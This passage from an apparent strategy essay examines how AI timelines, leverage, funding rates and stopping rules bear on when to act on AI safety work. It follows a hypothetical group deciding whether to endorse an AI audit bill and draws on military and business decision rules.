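The last two rows combine all the lowest or all the highest estimates, and perhaps no single researcher held either combination. But Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He claimed only that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, and that the models gave weak support for doing more to prepare for early arrival.

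Someone choosing between 2027 and 2035 can't use the figure of 3.3, because in 2015 "soon" covered both dates, but the same method works with shorter periods. Ord sees about a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI within five years and a 50 per cent chance by 2038, which leaves 30 per cent for the years in between. The midpoints of the two periods are about six years apart. If safety work grows by 20 per cent a year, it triples in that time. Assuming equal relevance, direct work on the earlier period is worth (20/30) × 3, or twice as much as work on the later one. Growth of 10 per cent a year would make the ratio 1.2, and 25 per cent would make it 2.5. So even someone with fairly long timelines has some reason to favour early dates, though a weaker one than the 2015 medians suggested.

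### Why no single range of dates suits everyone

In their note on leverage for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

- **The end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, in a world much like the present one. Safety organisations have plenty of money but can't spend most of it well in time.
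- **The end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. Governments and companies have had about ten years to get used to AI.
- **The end of 2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers understand the problem much better, but they may have little influence over whoever is building the systems.

Taylor and MacAskill also distinguish between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future that follows if there is no takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is better, so the benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. People who favour early dates usually ask only where they can reduce the risk most. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the future without a takeover is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. A group that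 could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. They think people who can start direct work today should plan for the early end of that range, since experienced staff will be scarce if time is short. Donors should plan for the late end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a year or two, and a longer wait gives new organisations time to grow. Donors may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour timelines of more than ten years, because humanity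 is then more likely to have a future to improve.

The estimate of 30 to 50 per cent is the weakest part of this argument. Each author multiplied four probabilities: that nobody seizes extreme power, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that humanity doesn't go wrong when reflecting on those values or combining them. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two. Without them, the advantage of 2035 falls to about 4 per cent on Taylor's numbers and 6 per cent on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her figures for the last two probabilities "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about the fourth.

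The comparison with 2045 also seems to contain an error. Taylor's four probabilities for that date multiply to 0.157, but she lists 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent. The two authors say that on another day they might easily have ranked 2027 highest, and that the numbers matter less than the reminder to count the value of the future at all. If they have overestimated the advantage of 2035, their advice for direct workers still holds, because a smaller advantage makes early dates more attractive.

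### How dangerous early arrival is

Leverage also depends on how likely things are to go well without any help. Delaney lists two opposing considerations. If the overall risk is low, most of the danger probably lies in unusually early arrival, when the world is least prepared, so safety work can prevent the most harm there. If the risk is very high, early arrival may be nearly hopeless, and people should work on the later scenarios in which they have a real chance.

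Suppose a project improves the odds of a good outcome by a tenth. If the chance of a good outcome was 50 per cent, it rises to 52.4 per cent. If it was 5 per cent, it rises to about 5.5, and if it was 95 per cent, to about 95.4. The project therefore raises that chance by roughly five times as much when the outcome is a toss-up as when success or failure is nearly certain.

Two people with identical timelines could therefore reasonably plan for different dates. Someone who thinks early arrival has about even odds of ending in disaster, and that late arrival is fairly safe, should concentrate on the early dates. The late dates should get more attention from someone who thinks early arrival almost always ends in disaster and late arrival has about even odds. The audit group might settle how likely it thinks disaster is in each case before it argues about another forecast.

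### Projects that take years

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview he recorded in July, when his median was still 2038. Ord thinks everyone's distribution should be about this broad, because well-informed people still disagree so much.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real effect. Since he sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, a book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if there were no deadline. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought it was too late to write another, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

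The loss is much larger on shorter timelines. At a constant rate with a four-year median, the book would keep 42 per cent of its value. At the lower of the AI Futures Project's two rates, 38 per cent a year, it would keep 15 per cent. Even these losses matter only if the person has an alternative that is nearly as good. Ord guesses that somebody whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks even a 50 per cent loss is acceptable if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good.

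Ord supports this with examples of long projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 have joined. He also watched AI governance grow within ten years from an idea he didn't recognise into a profession with hundreds of members. Long projects can grow enormously, as these did, but Ord doesn't count failures such as MIRI's search for a different foundation for AI. A group that estimates its own chances from his examples will probably be too optimistic.

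Long plans also have to work in a world that is hard to foresee. Ord expects that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, mass unemployment and much stronger public feeling about AI. He advises people who take late arrival seriously to rely less on plans that fit only today's circumstances. An audit law that applies above a fixed amount of computing power, as the Illinois law does, is such a plan unless somebody can adjust the threshold.

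None of this justifies putting off the decision. Ord's warning that waiting for certainty is itself a choice applies equally to people who expect late arrival. He compares officials who pick whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

### Starting with early plans and switching later

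Someone who can't decide between early and late arrival might prepare for early arrival first and change plans if it doesn't happen. Delaney argues that this is easier than the reverse. If AI turns out to be far off, there is time to make a new plan, but someone three years into a ten-year plan can't catch up if AI is only months away. The exception is work that must be done in sequence over many years, such as building a community or negotiating some kinds of treaty, which no one can rush at the end.

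The size of this advantage depends on how much value the long plan loses by starting late. Suppose AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in the next four years. If it does, an early plan is worth 1 and a long plan nothing. If it doesn't, a long plan is worth 1 if it starts today and somewhat less if it starts in four years. By starting with the early plan, the group gains 0.3 on average and loses 0.7 times the value that the delay destroys. It should start with the early plan unless the delay would destroy more than about 43 per cent of the long plan's value (0.3/0.7).

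A research report on auditing could probably wait four years without losing that much of its value. A network of trained auditors that grows by 20 per cent a year could not, because a four-year delay would leave it about half as large at any later date. The limit also falls if the long plan is already the better one. When the long plan would do three times as much good as the early plan, the group should start it now if waiting would reduce its value by more than 14 per cent.

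In a comment on Ord's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Delaney about the asymmetry. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival is usually less useful if AI comes early. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) adds that long-term investments differ in flexibility. A master's degree still helps if AI arrives in the early 2030s, whereas researchers preparing for a distant arrival have to guess what the technology will look like.

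### What would settle the disagreement

Greenblatt accepts that timelines should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short ones. He gives full automation of AI research about a 50 per cent chance within five years, whereas Ord gives transformative AI about 20 per cent. Greenblatt also thinks work has more leverage if AI arrives early.

Suppose a person can choose between a short project, which starts to help at once, and a long one, which helps only if AI takes more than five years to arrive. The table shows how many times better the long project has to be, when AI arrives late enough for it to help, for the two to be equally good on average. In the last column, the short project has three times as much leverage if AI arrives within five years.

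| Chance of arrival within five years | Equal leverage | Triple leverage on early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2 times | 4 times |

Both men should choose the long project if it is ten times better, and neither should if it is only slightly better. They disagree in practice only about projects in between, such as one that is three times better. The comparison is rough because they forecast different events, and automated AI research may come well before AI transforms the world.

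The triple leverage comes from tlevin, who uses it to assess a two-year master's degree that would start in January 2027 and make a person 40 per cent more effective each year until 2036. tlevin plans around the dates of the most important decisions about AI instead of the arrival date. Greenblatt expects about 15 per cent of these decisions' importance to fall before 2029 and 45 per cent between 2029 and 2036. A student gives up the 15 and gains 40 per cent of the 45, which is 18, so the degree is just worthwhile. If early decisions offer three times the leverage, the student gives up three times 15, or 45, to gain the same 18, and the degree is no longer worthwhile.

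The answer changes even if early leverage is only slightly more than 1.2 times later leverage, so it depends on a ratio nobody has measured. tlevin adapted the factor of three from a 2024 survey in which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving asked its own staff a slightly different question, and admits that the figure may be completely wrong. Better forecasts of AI progress would narrow the gap between Ord's 20 per cent and Greenblatt's 50 per cent, but would do little to help estimate leverage. Estimating leverage would require comparing what similar projects achieved when few people worked on a problem and when many did.

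They also disagree about what the field is already doing. In a comment on Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026), Ord wrote that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and fund much of AI safety, have gone beyond hedging against early AI to "more of a full-on bet". tlevin isn't sure the field's present allocation is far wrong. This matters because most of the case for early dates in Cotton-Barratt's model came from the researchers' expectation in 2015 that later arrival would get ten times as much work. If the field now works mainly on early arrival, that factor has shrunk and the case is weaker. Neither Ord nor tlevin gives figures, but a grant-maker could start collecting them by sorting its grants by the year in which each should produce results.

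Part of the disagreement is about aims, so forecasts can't resolve it. Greenblatt says the most persuasive counterargument is that much of the work should go to improving the future rather than preventing a takeover, in which case planning for later dates may offer more leverage. He doesn't accept this argument, but is very unsure.

Wiblin reports that Ord wants people to specialise in particular arrival dates, so long as the field as a whole prepares for each plausible period. Delaney would have people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs concentrate on very early arrival and high-school students on late arrival, even if they all believe the same forecast. The audit group has a legislator's attention now and funding for two years, so it is better placed to run a pilot audit or improve a bill than to build a ten-year training programme, which it could leave to a university.

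## Deciding what to settle now and what to leave for later

The audit group can sort its open questions the same way as its projects. It can stop deliberating on one question and continue with another, though so far it has treated deliberation as a single activity that ends on one day.

Suppose an endorsement today is worth 28 points, as before, and three questions remain. Finding out who would choose the auditors takes two weeks and should add 12 points. Working out which companies the law should cover takes four weeks and should add 2. Improving the forecast of transformative AI takes ten weeks and should add 1. At a closing rate of 5 per cent a month, each week of delay loses about 0.3 points at first, and nearly 0.5 once the first answer has raised the endorsement's value to 40. The group should answer the first question, which adds 6 points a week. The second adds 0.5 a week, barely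 enough to make up for the delay. The group should drop the third, which adds only 0.1 a week.

This comparison assumes that a question is equally hard to answer whenever the group gets to it. In practice, some questions become much easier with time, while others are only useful to answer early.

### Ord's reasons for working early or late

In his 2014 essay on timing, Ord weighed the nearsightedness described at the start against four effects that favour early work. One is *course setting*, also described there. *Self-improvement*, such as training, is worth more early because people can use a new skill for longer. *Growth* means turning an hour of work into more hours later, for example by investing money or recruiting people. *Serial depth* matters when a project's stages must be done one after another, like building the floors of a skyscraper.

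Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. He therefore assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, and advised the field to spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. The table shows how some of these effects change when only three years are left.

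| | 30 years left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Hours gained later from one hour of recruiting, if the movement grows 17% a year | 100 | 1.6 |
| Value of $1 invested at 3% a year | $2.43 | $1.09 |
| Rise in output needed to justify a year of training | 3.4% | 50% |
| Share of the remaining time lost by a month in the wrong direction | 0.3% | 3% |
| Latest start for a project with two years of successive stages | After 28 years | After 1 year |

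Ord gives the example that an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of work, which requires growth of 17 per cent a year over 30 years. Over three years, growth gives little reason to postpone direct work. Long training courses are rarely worthwhile over that period either, but a month's course needs to raise output by only about 3 per cent to make up for the time it takes.

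With 36 months left, a change of direction can improve less future work than it could on a timeline ten times as long, and each month of delay uses up ten times as large a share of the time available. The group should therefore check its direction first and keep the check short. A six-month review would have to make the remaining 30 months at least 20 per cent more productive to make up for the time it took.

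Ord gave several reasons why early research might be wasted, and a three-year timeline weakens some more than others. Nearsightedness matters less, since a researcher is less likely to have picked the wrong risk altogether. But it is still quite possible that better tools, especially AI systems, will soon do her work in a fraction of the time.

Serial depth was the effect Ord felt least sure about. The business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most, which hardly constrains a 30-year plan. On a three-year plan, the same constraint may determine what the group does first. If the audit law needs two years to produce its first audits, the group has to start within a year or choose something else.

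Ord also made an exception for early research on specific risks when it helps with course setting, for instance by showing whether a risk is credible. A pilot audit could help the group set its course, and it might also be useful in its own right.

### How fast to spend

A funder faces a similar choice between spending money now and saving it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year she can spend on research or on influence over AI development, or save and earn a return.

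Spending on research and spending on influence each build up a stock, but with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces only 1.15 times as much new influence. Influence also fades, with a half-life of just under three years, and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. The chance of success depends on both stocks and follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation raises it a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

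The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year, were roughly these:

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | under 10% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | under 10% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that the field was spending at most 3 per cent.

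At medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39 per cent better with a 2030 median, and 15 per cent better with a 2040 median, than spending 2 per cent a year on research and 2 per cent on influence indefinitely. It is usually only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending whatever the capital earns each year. These are relative gains, so a 15 per cent improvement would raise a 30 per cent chance of success to 34.5 per cent. A funder who is spending far too slowly can therefore get much of the benefit from a crude rule, such as spending each year's earnings.

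The model can also include a late "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The result is 36 per cent better than with no alarm if she can then spend a tenth of her money over six months, and 56 per cent better if she can spend a fifth over a year. Yudkowsky argued in his essay that nobody should count on such an alarm. Both figures are also doubtful because a commenter found that the value of spending after the alarm seemed to depend on the model's units of money. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error doesn't affect them.

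The other inputs are shaky too. There are about 40 of them, and Cook admitted to thinking about some for no more than five minutes. The estimate of available money started from $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model was published. In the model, saved money always grows, but a real funder can lose savings suddenly, just as a political window can close suddenly.

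*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simpler model with lower spending rates. With a 2050 median, spending peaks at about 3 per cent a year, and with a median ten years away it is still only 5 per cent. One reason is that money left over after AGI still has value in this model. An earlier draft that counted only survival gave much faster spending. In both models, shorter timelines lead to faster spending, but a funder has to decide what her money would be worth after AGI before she can use either set of numbers.

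The commenter who found the units problem had a more basic objection, which was that each funder's best choice depends on how the others respond, so several funders can't be modelled as one. Suppose the best annual spending rate for the whole field is 12 per cent, and funders with nine-tenths of the money spend 3 per cent. The remaining funder would have to spend 93 per cent of her own capital in one year to bring the field up to 12 per cent. If the others responded by spending nothing that year, the field's total would be only 9.3 per cent, and she would have almost no money left for the next year. Cook thought that funders with a shared goal behave enough like a single funder for the model to be useful. That is plausible for funders who talk to each other, but a small donor still needs to consider what the others will do.

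Another commenter suspected that spending so much faster might do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for waste. The model leaves this out because it assumes that extra spending always helps a little. If the good projects have run out, the funder can't use the model's spending rates at all.

### When to stop refining a forecast

A funder might respond to these tables by commissioning better forecasts. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate how much she would gain. He compared short timelines (median 2027) with medium ones (median 2039). If a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines becomes nearly certain of short ones, changing her spending to match gains her about 40 per cent, judged by her new beliefs. The opposite change gains her about 20 per cent. However, in discussing his full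 results, Cook writes that people wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures.

Small corrections to the funder's credence in short timelines are worth far less. She gains little or nothing from a change of less than ten percentage points, and even moving from 40 to 60 per cent hardly alters the best schedule.

The 40 per cent also overstates what a forecasting project is worth before anyone has done it. A funder who is 95 per cent sure of medium timelines should put the chance that the project will make her certain of short ones at 5 per cent at most. If the chance were higher, she shouldn't be 95 per cent sure now. Her expected gain from such a reversal is therefore at most about 2 per cent (0.05 × 40). People who suspect they are overconfident, or who have mostly copied their timelines from others, can reasonably hope for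 a larger gain.

She can therefore stop refining her forecast for the budget once she no longer expects it to move by more than about ten points. She may need a more precise forecast to choose between projects, because a training programme and a pilot audit suit very different arrival dates.

### Leaving questions to later AI systems

*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author, argues that people should deliberately postpone many strategy questions because AI systems may soon do strategy research themselves. There are already more open questions than researchers can handle. The essay estimates that AI will eventually make the world's capacity for strategy research 100 times larger, perhaps in about five years, with a rough range of 1.5 to 15. One more paper today adds very little to a question that will get that much attention before anyone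 needs the answer, so researchers should concentrate on decisions that people have to make sooner.

On this view, people can postpone designing a legal system for superintelligent agents or deciding how to divide up distant galaxies. They should keep working on whether early AI systems could seize power, which of society's checks and balances will stop working, and what to automate first. Questions about more distant periods should be more general. The essay also recommends doing some basic conceptual work now, because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. It recommends a quick first answer to most of the postponed questions, in case the help never comes.

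One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted the reasoning but not the level of confidence. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do the work in time, work today loses about half its value, and at 90 per cent it loses nine-tenths. A person's best project is often more than twice as good as her second best, so halving its value may not change what she should do. But if each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress, the field should put half as much total work as it otherwise would into a question that AI has a 50 per cent chance of handling in time, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90 per cent.

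The commenter doubted that the chance would often exceed 90 per cent, because outsiders may not have access to the best systems and AI may become good at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. In the discussion under *Which questions can't we punt?*, a co-author replied that 90 per cent is not so hard to reach for distant problems. Before the industrial revolution, people could have safely predicted that the world would be much better at thinking about space by the time anyone went to the moon. That reasoning seems right for questions about galaxies, but it is a poor guide to an audit law that has to work within a few years.

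80,000 Hours' career guide *Macrostrategy research* says that AI tools may make this research easier later, but that it is unwise to count on automating it soon. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always delegate the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI. Some early decisions also have lasting effects. For example, rules and protocols from the internet's first decades still shape it, although far more people now understand their effects.

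Whether to trust AI advice is a separate problem. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 discussion of business strategy, reports that AI can already produce plausible strategic options of nearly professional quality, but argues that people must remain accountable for the results. Plausibility gives the audit group little assurance, since the group may not find out for years whether a piece of advice was good. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors themselves worry that early systems could bury researchers in convincing rubbish. Another commenter suggested doing some postponable work now, because it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. The group could work out the auditor clause itself and then see whether an AI system finds the same weakness.

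Even trustworthy AI advice is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. That depends on the gap between when AI can give good advice and when the window for acting closes. Shorter timelines may bring both dates forward, so they don't determine on their own whether the gap is long enough. If AI can give good advice six months before transformative AI arrives, it can still improve a company's internal rules, but not a law with a two-year lead time. Building coalitions and monitoring for new diseases also take time, which more thinking can't replace.

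Suppose the group's choice is worth 0.4 today and would be worth 0.9 with good AI advice, which might be available in a year. If the advice doesn't come, the group acts on what it knows now. With a four-year median for AI and no other deadline, it should wait if it sees more than a 15 per cent chance of getting the advice. If the choice also depends on the political window, with its two-year median, the required chance rises to about 55 per cent. So the same group could sensibly leave a question about its general strategy to AI but decide about a current bill itself.

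### A sorting test

The group can go through its list of questions with the following test, stopping at the first row that fits.

| Test | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The group would act the same way whatever the answer | Drop it | Whether AGI is likelier in 2031 or 2033 |
| A wrong guess would be hard to correct after the vote, and the group can find out in time | Settle it before endorsing | Whether developers may choose their own auditors |
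| The answer needs years of successive steps | Start now, but don't wait for it | Whether repeated audits in Illinois make companies more careful |
| People will need the answer before they can get and use reliable AI advice | Set a date for it after the vote | Where to set the computing threshold, if an agency can adjust it |
| None of the above | Write a one-page answer and leave the rest to later AI | What legal rights a superintelligent system should have |

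Whether to settle a question now or later can depend on the wording of the bill. If legislators write the computing threshold into the law itself, only another vote can change it, so the group should settle the threshold question before endorsing the bill, even though four weeks of work on it seemed barely worthwhile at the start.

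## What military and business rules say about acting on incomplete information

Military officers and company executives use rough rules and rarely calculate closing rates or learning half-lives. Two of the best-known rules give the percentage of information a person needs before acting. Such a rule would be convenient for the audit group, which has a list of questions to settle before it endorses the bill. The group could avoid a lot of argument if it knew that answering seven in ten was enough.

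### Rules that give a percentage

Colin Powell chaired the American Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1989 to 1993. In *A Leadership Primer*, Powell (1997) gave the formula P = 40 to 70, where P is the probability of success and the numbers are the percentage of information acquired. Powell advised leaders to "go with your gut" once their information is in that range.

A comment under the formula explains it differently, advising against acting with less than a 40 per cent chance of being right and against waiting until you are certain, because by then it is almost always too late. The version by Powell and Harari (2021) attributes the comment to Oren Harari, a professor at the University of San Francisco, rather than to Powell. Harari later reprinted the primer as an appendix to his book, *The Leadership Secrets of Colin Powell* (Harari, 2002). The primer is a set of slides and offers no evidence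 for either number.

The formula and the comment confuse how much a person knows with how likely they are to be right. A general may know nearly everything about a landing and still give it an even chance, because it depends on the weather. If the numbers mean the chance of being right, they don't suit every decision. In the earlier example, the group's endorsement gained 100 points if the law helped and lost 80 if it did harm. At a 40 per cent chance of being right, endorsing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8 points, so Powell's minimum is too low in this case. If the group could get a bad law repealed and lose only 10 points, endorsing would be worth 34 points at the same odds, and would be better than staying out at any chance above about 9 per cent.

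Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, wrote in an April 2017 letter to shareholders that people should probably make most decisions with about 70 per cent of the information they wish they had, and that anyone who waits for 90 per cent is usually being slow. He argued that being wrong does less harm than people expect to a company that is good at correcting its mistakes, whereas being slow is sure to harm it. He based this on his experience of running Amazon and gave no data.

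### What 70 per cent of the information could mean

A 70 per cent rule is unreliable if the group applies it in the simplest way, by listing ten questions and acting when it has answered seven, because the questions are not equally important. The group would be acting too soon if one of the remaining three is who chooses the auditors, but it could have stopped earlier if none of them could change its mind. A member who wants more study can also add ten questions to the list, which cuts the share answered from 70 to 35 per cent.

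The list also leaves out anything nobody has thought of. *The Nature of Command and Control*, the first chapter of a US Marine Corps manual, warns commanders that they will be aware of only some of the gaps in their knowledge. It quotes the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that three quarters of the factors behind action in war were more or less uncertain. Taken literally, that estimate would put almost every commander below Powell's 40 per cent.

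A better reading is that the group should act once its choice would be worth 70 per cent of what it would be worth with full knowledge. Under the stopping formula, the group should stop at M/(M + H) of the full value, where M is the median window and H is the learning half-life. That fraction is 70 per cent only if the median window is about 2.3 times the half-life. It is 40 per cent if the window is two-thirds of the half-life, and 90 per cent if the window is nine times as long as the half-life.

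For the audit group, whose median window is 13 and a half months, stopping at 70 per cent can be too early or too late. If its half-life is eight weeks, the group should keep deliberating for about four months, until its choice is worth 88 per cent of the full value. Stopping at 70 per cent, after less than seven weeks, would lower the value of its plan from 43 to 39 points. If its half-life is a year, reaching 70 per cent would take ten months, and the plan would be worth only 25 points, compared with 28 if the group endorsed today.

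The group can replace the percentage with a stopping condition that doesn't require it to know the total. It should answer another question only if

q × g > λ × w × V

where q is the chance that the answer changes its choice, g is the gain if it does, w is the number of weeks the answer takes, λ is the weekly closing rate and V is what the choice is worth now. At 5 per cent a month, λ is about 1.2 per cent a week. If V is 40 points, a question that takes three weeks costs about 1.4 points in delay. With a 5 per cent chance of an answer that would gain the group 30 points, the question is worth 1.5 points and only just passes. If the chance is 2 per cent, it fails. When no question or useful combination of questions passes, the group should stop, whether it has answered three of its ten questions or nine.

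### Deciding faster than an enemy

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997), a manual that all Marines are supposed to read, instructs them not to strive for certainty before they act. It holds that "any decision is generally better than no decision", because an officer who fails to decide gives the initiative to the enemy. It sets no percentage threshold for acting. The manual makes an exception for deliberate planning, when time is not the limiting factor and officers should not rush. It also distinguishes accepting risk from gambling everything on one improbable event.

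The chapter on command and control lists three problems with gathering more information in war. What a commander knows goes out of date while she learns more, the enemy may act in the meantime, and she can only process so much before she has to move. The aim is to be fast, "at least faster than the enemy".

Information about AI also goes out of date. If the audit group's answers become obsolete at a rate of 10 per cent a month and its learning half-life is eight weeks, it can never have more than about 79 per cent of the current answers, because at that level old ones expire as quickly as it finds new ones. With a half-life of a year, the limit is about 37 per cent, so a group that waited for 40 per cent before acting would never act.

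An organization can also deal with uncertainty by reducing how much certainty it needs. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* gives this as the purpose of *mission command*, in which a senior officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. They can then react to events without waiting for orders. For example, the audit group could tell the staff member it sends to the legislature that the auditors must stay independent of the companies, and let her respond to amendments herself. That way the group wouldn't have to predict every amendment, though it would need to trust her judgement.

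The idea of beating an enemy by deciding faster owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who set out his theory mostly in briefings. He described a four-step loop in which a pilot observes what is happening, orients himself by interpreting it in light of his experience, decides, and acts, which gives him something new to observe. *The OODA Loop, Pt. 2* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2013) quotes his advice to operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or get inside the adversary's loop. The slower side then keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

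Boyd drew partly on air combat in the Korean War, where American pilots could see out of the cockpit better and change manoeuvre faster than their opponents. Jim Storr, a former British Army officer, objected in *The Human Face of War* (2009) to generalising from air combat to war as a whole, and doubted that people decide in the loop Boyd described. Frans Osinga, a Dutch officer who wrote a detailed study of Boyd, argued that admirers who reduce the theory to speed miss how much Boyd cared about orientation, and that a pilot who misreads the situation gains nothing by going through the loop faster.

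Deciding faster also helps little when there is nothing new to observe. If the audit group learns about the effects of audits once a year, deciding every week won't improve its understanding of them.

### Leaving time for other people

US Army officers learn that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to the units below it. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025) gives the example of a company commander who has three hours before his unit moves and so must finish his plan within one hour. Perez argues that a shortage of time doesn't excuse breaking the rule, because subordinates have to make and rehearse their own plans.

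The time each level of command spends planning leaves less for the levels below it. In the U.S. Army's *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations), trainers recommend that a brigade with three days before a battle use only 24 hours. If the battalion and the company below it also use a third of the time they receive, the platoon gets about 21 hours. If all three levels use half, the platoon gets nine hours.

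Giving the headquarters one third of the time makes sense if preparation matters more than planning. Suppose the result is proportional to x^p × (1 − x)^q, where x is the headquarters' share of the time and p and q measure how much planning and preparation matter. The best share is p/(p + q), which is one third when q is twice p, meaning that 1 per cent more preparation time improves the result by twice as much as 1 per cent more planning time. The Army has no such measurement to support the rule, but it does have experience from its training centres. Rosenberger's *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3* reports that the center's resident opposing force, which visiting units fight against, spends most of its available time preparing. But this force also gets far more practice than the visiting units, so its habits can't show how much the division of time contributes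 to its performance.

Trainers complained in *Develop and Complete Plans or Orders* that most units managed their time badly even though their commanders acknowledged the rule. Soldier Systems, a military trade website, points out that a late plan takes time away from the platoon and its squad leaders.

The audit group is like a headquarters, because other people do most of the work on an audit law. If it wants the first audits by the end of 2028, it has about 25 months from early December 2026. Under the one-third rule, it can deliberate for about eight months, leaving less than 17 for everyone else. But the 20-month lead time used earlier leaves the group only about five months. The one-third rule is useful when nobody has yet worked out how long the others need.

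*Planning*, a U.S. Army article on preventable mistakes, cites a field manual that suggests a headquarters spend 30 per cent of its own planning time on understanding the mission and 20 per cent on developing possible courses of action. The article criticizes staffs for going straight to developing options. An audit group makes the same mistake if it starts debating its position before everyone has read the bill.

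### Recognising a workable option

To study how people choose under extreme time pressure, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986). The interviews covered 156 decisions from 32 difficult incidents. The researchers found any sign that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent of the decisions. In more than 80 per cent, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation, which brought a familiar action to mind.

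According to Klein, the commander then imagines carrying out the action. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If he sees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he moves on to the next option that comes to mind. He takes the first option that will work instead of looking for the best one.

The interviews show how experienced commanders remember deciding, but they don't prove that the commanders decided well. Fallesen's *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (1993) reviewed some twenty years of research on army planners and concluded that working from a single option could speed up planning with no apparent loss of effectiveness. Planners who decided earlier than the official procedure allowed, and evaluated options one after another, did as well as or better than those who followed the procedure.

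Fallesen also found that staffs that succeeded in battle tended to decide early and to spend more time acquiring and understanding information. Better planners looked for ways their plans could go wrong. In some cases, staffs shared only 17 per cent of the significant information among themselves, so the six members of the audit group might ask each other what they already know before commissioning a study.

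In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that this kind of recognition should be trusted only when the situation contains regular cues and the person has had enough chances to learn them. Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters usually don't.

The Marine Corps takes a similar view in its manual on command. It recommends intuition for most decisions in battle, but sees some merit in comparing options methodically when commanders are inexperienced or face a new kind of problem. Choosing how to make transformative AI safe is a new kind of problem. A former legislator who has seen dozens of bills stall in committee may recognise when another is about to, but nobody has comparable experience of how audit laws affect the development of dangerous AI.

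### Whether fast companies do better

In business, the best-known study of decision speed is Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). She interviewed executives at eight microcomputer firms about major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. The fast firms decided within about four months, and the slow ones took about six to eighteen. The fast firms used more information, considered more alternatives, and performed better.

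In her explanation, executives at the fast firms could decide quickly partly because they tracked orders, inventory and cash constantly, so they didn't have to start a study for each decision. They also compared several alternatives at once, which exposed the weaknesses of each and gave them a fallback if their first choice failed. Slow teams tended to investigate one option thoroughly before looking for another. Many fast teams relied on an experienced adviser. When a fast team couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice.

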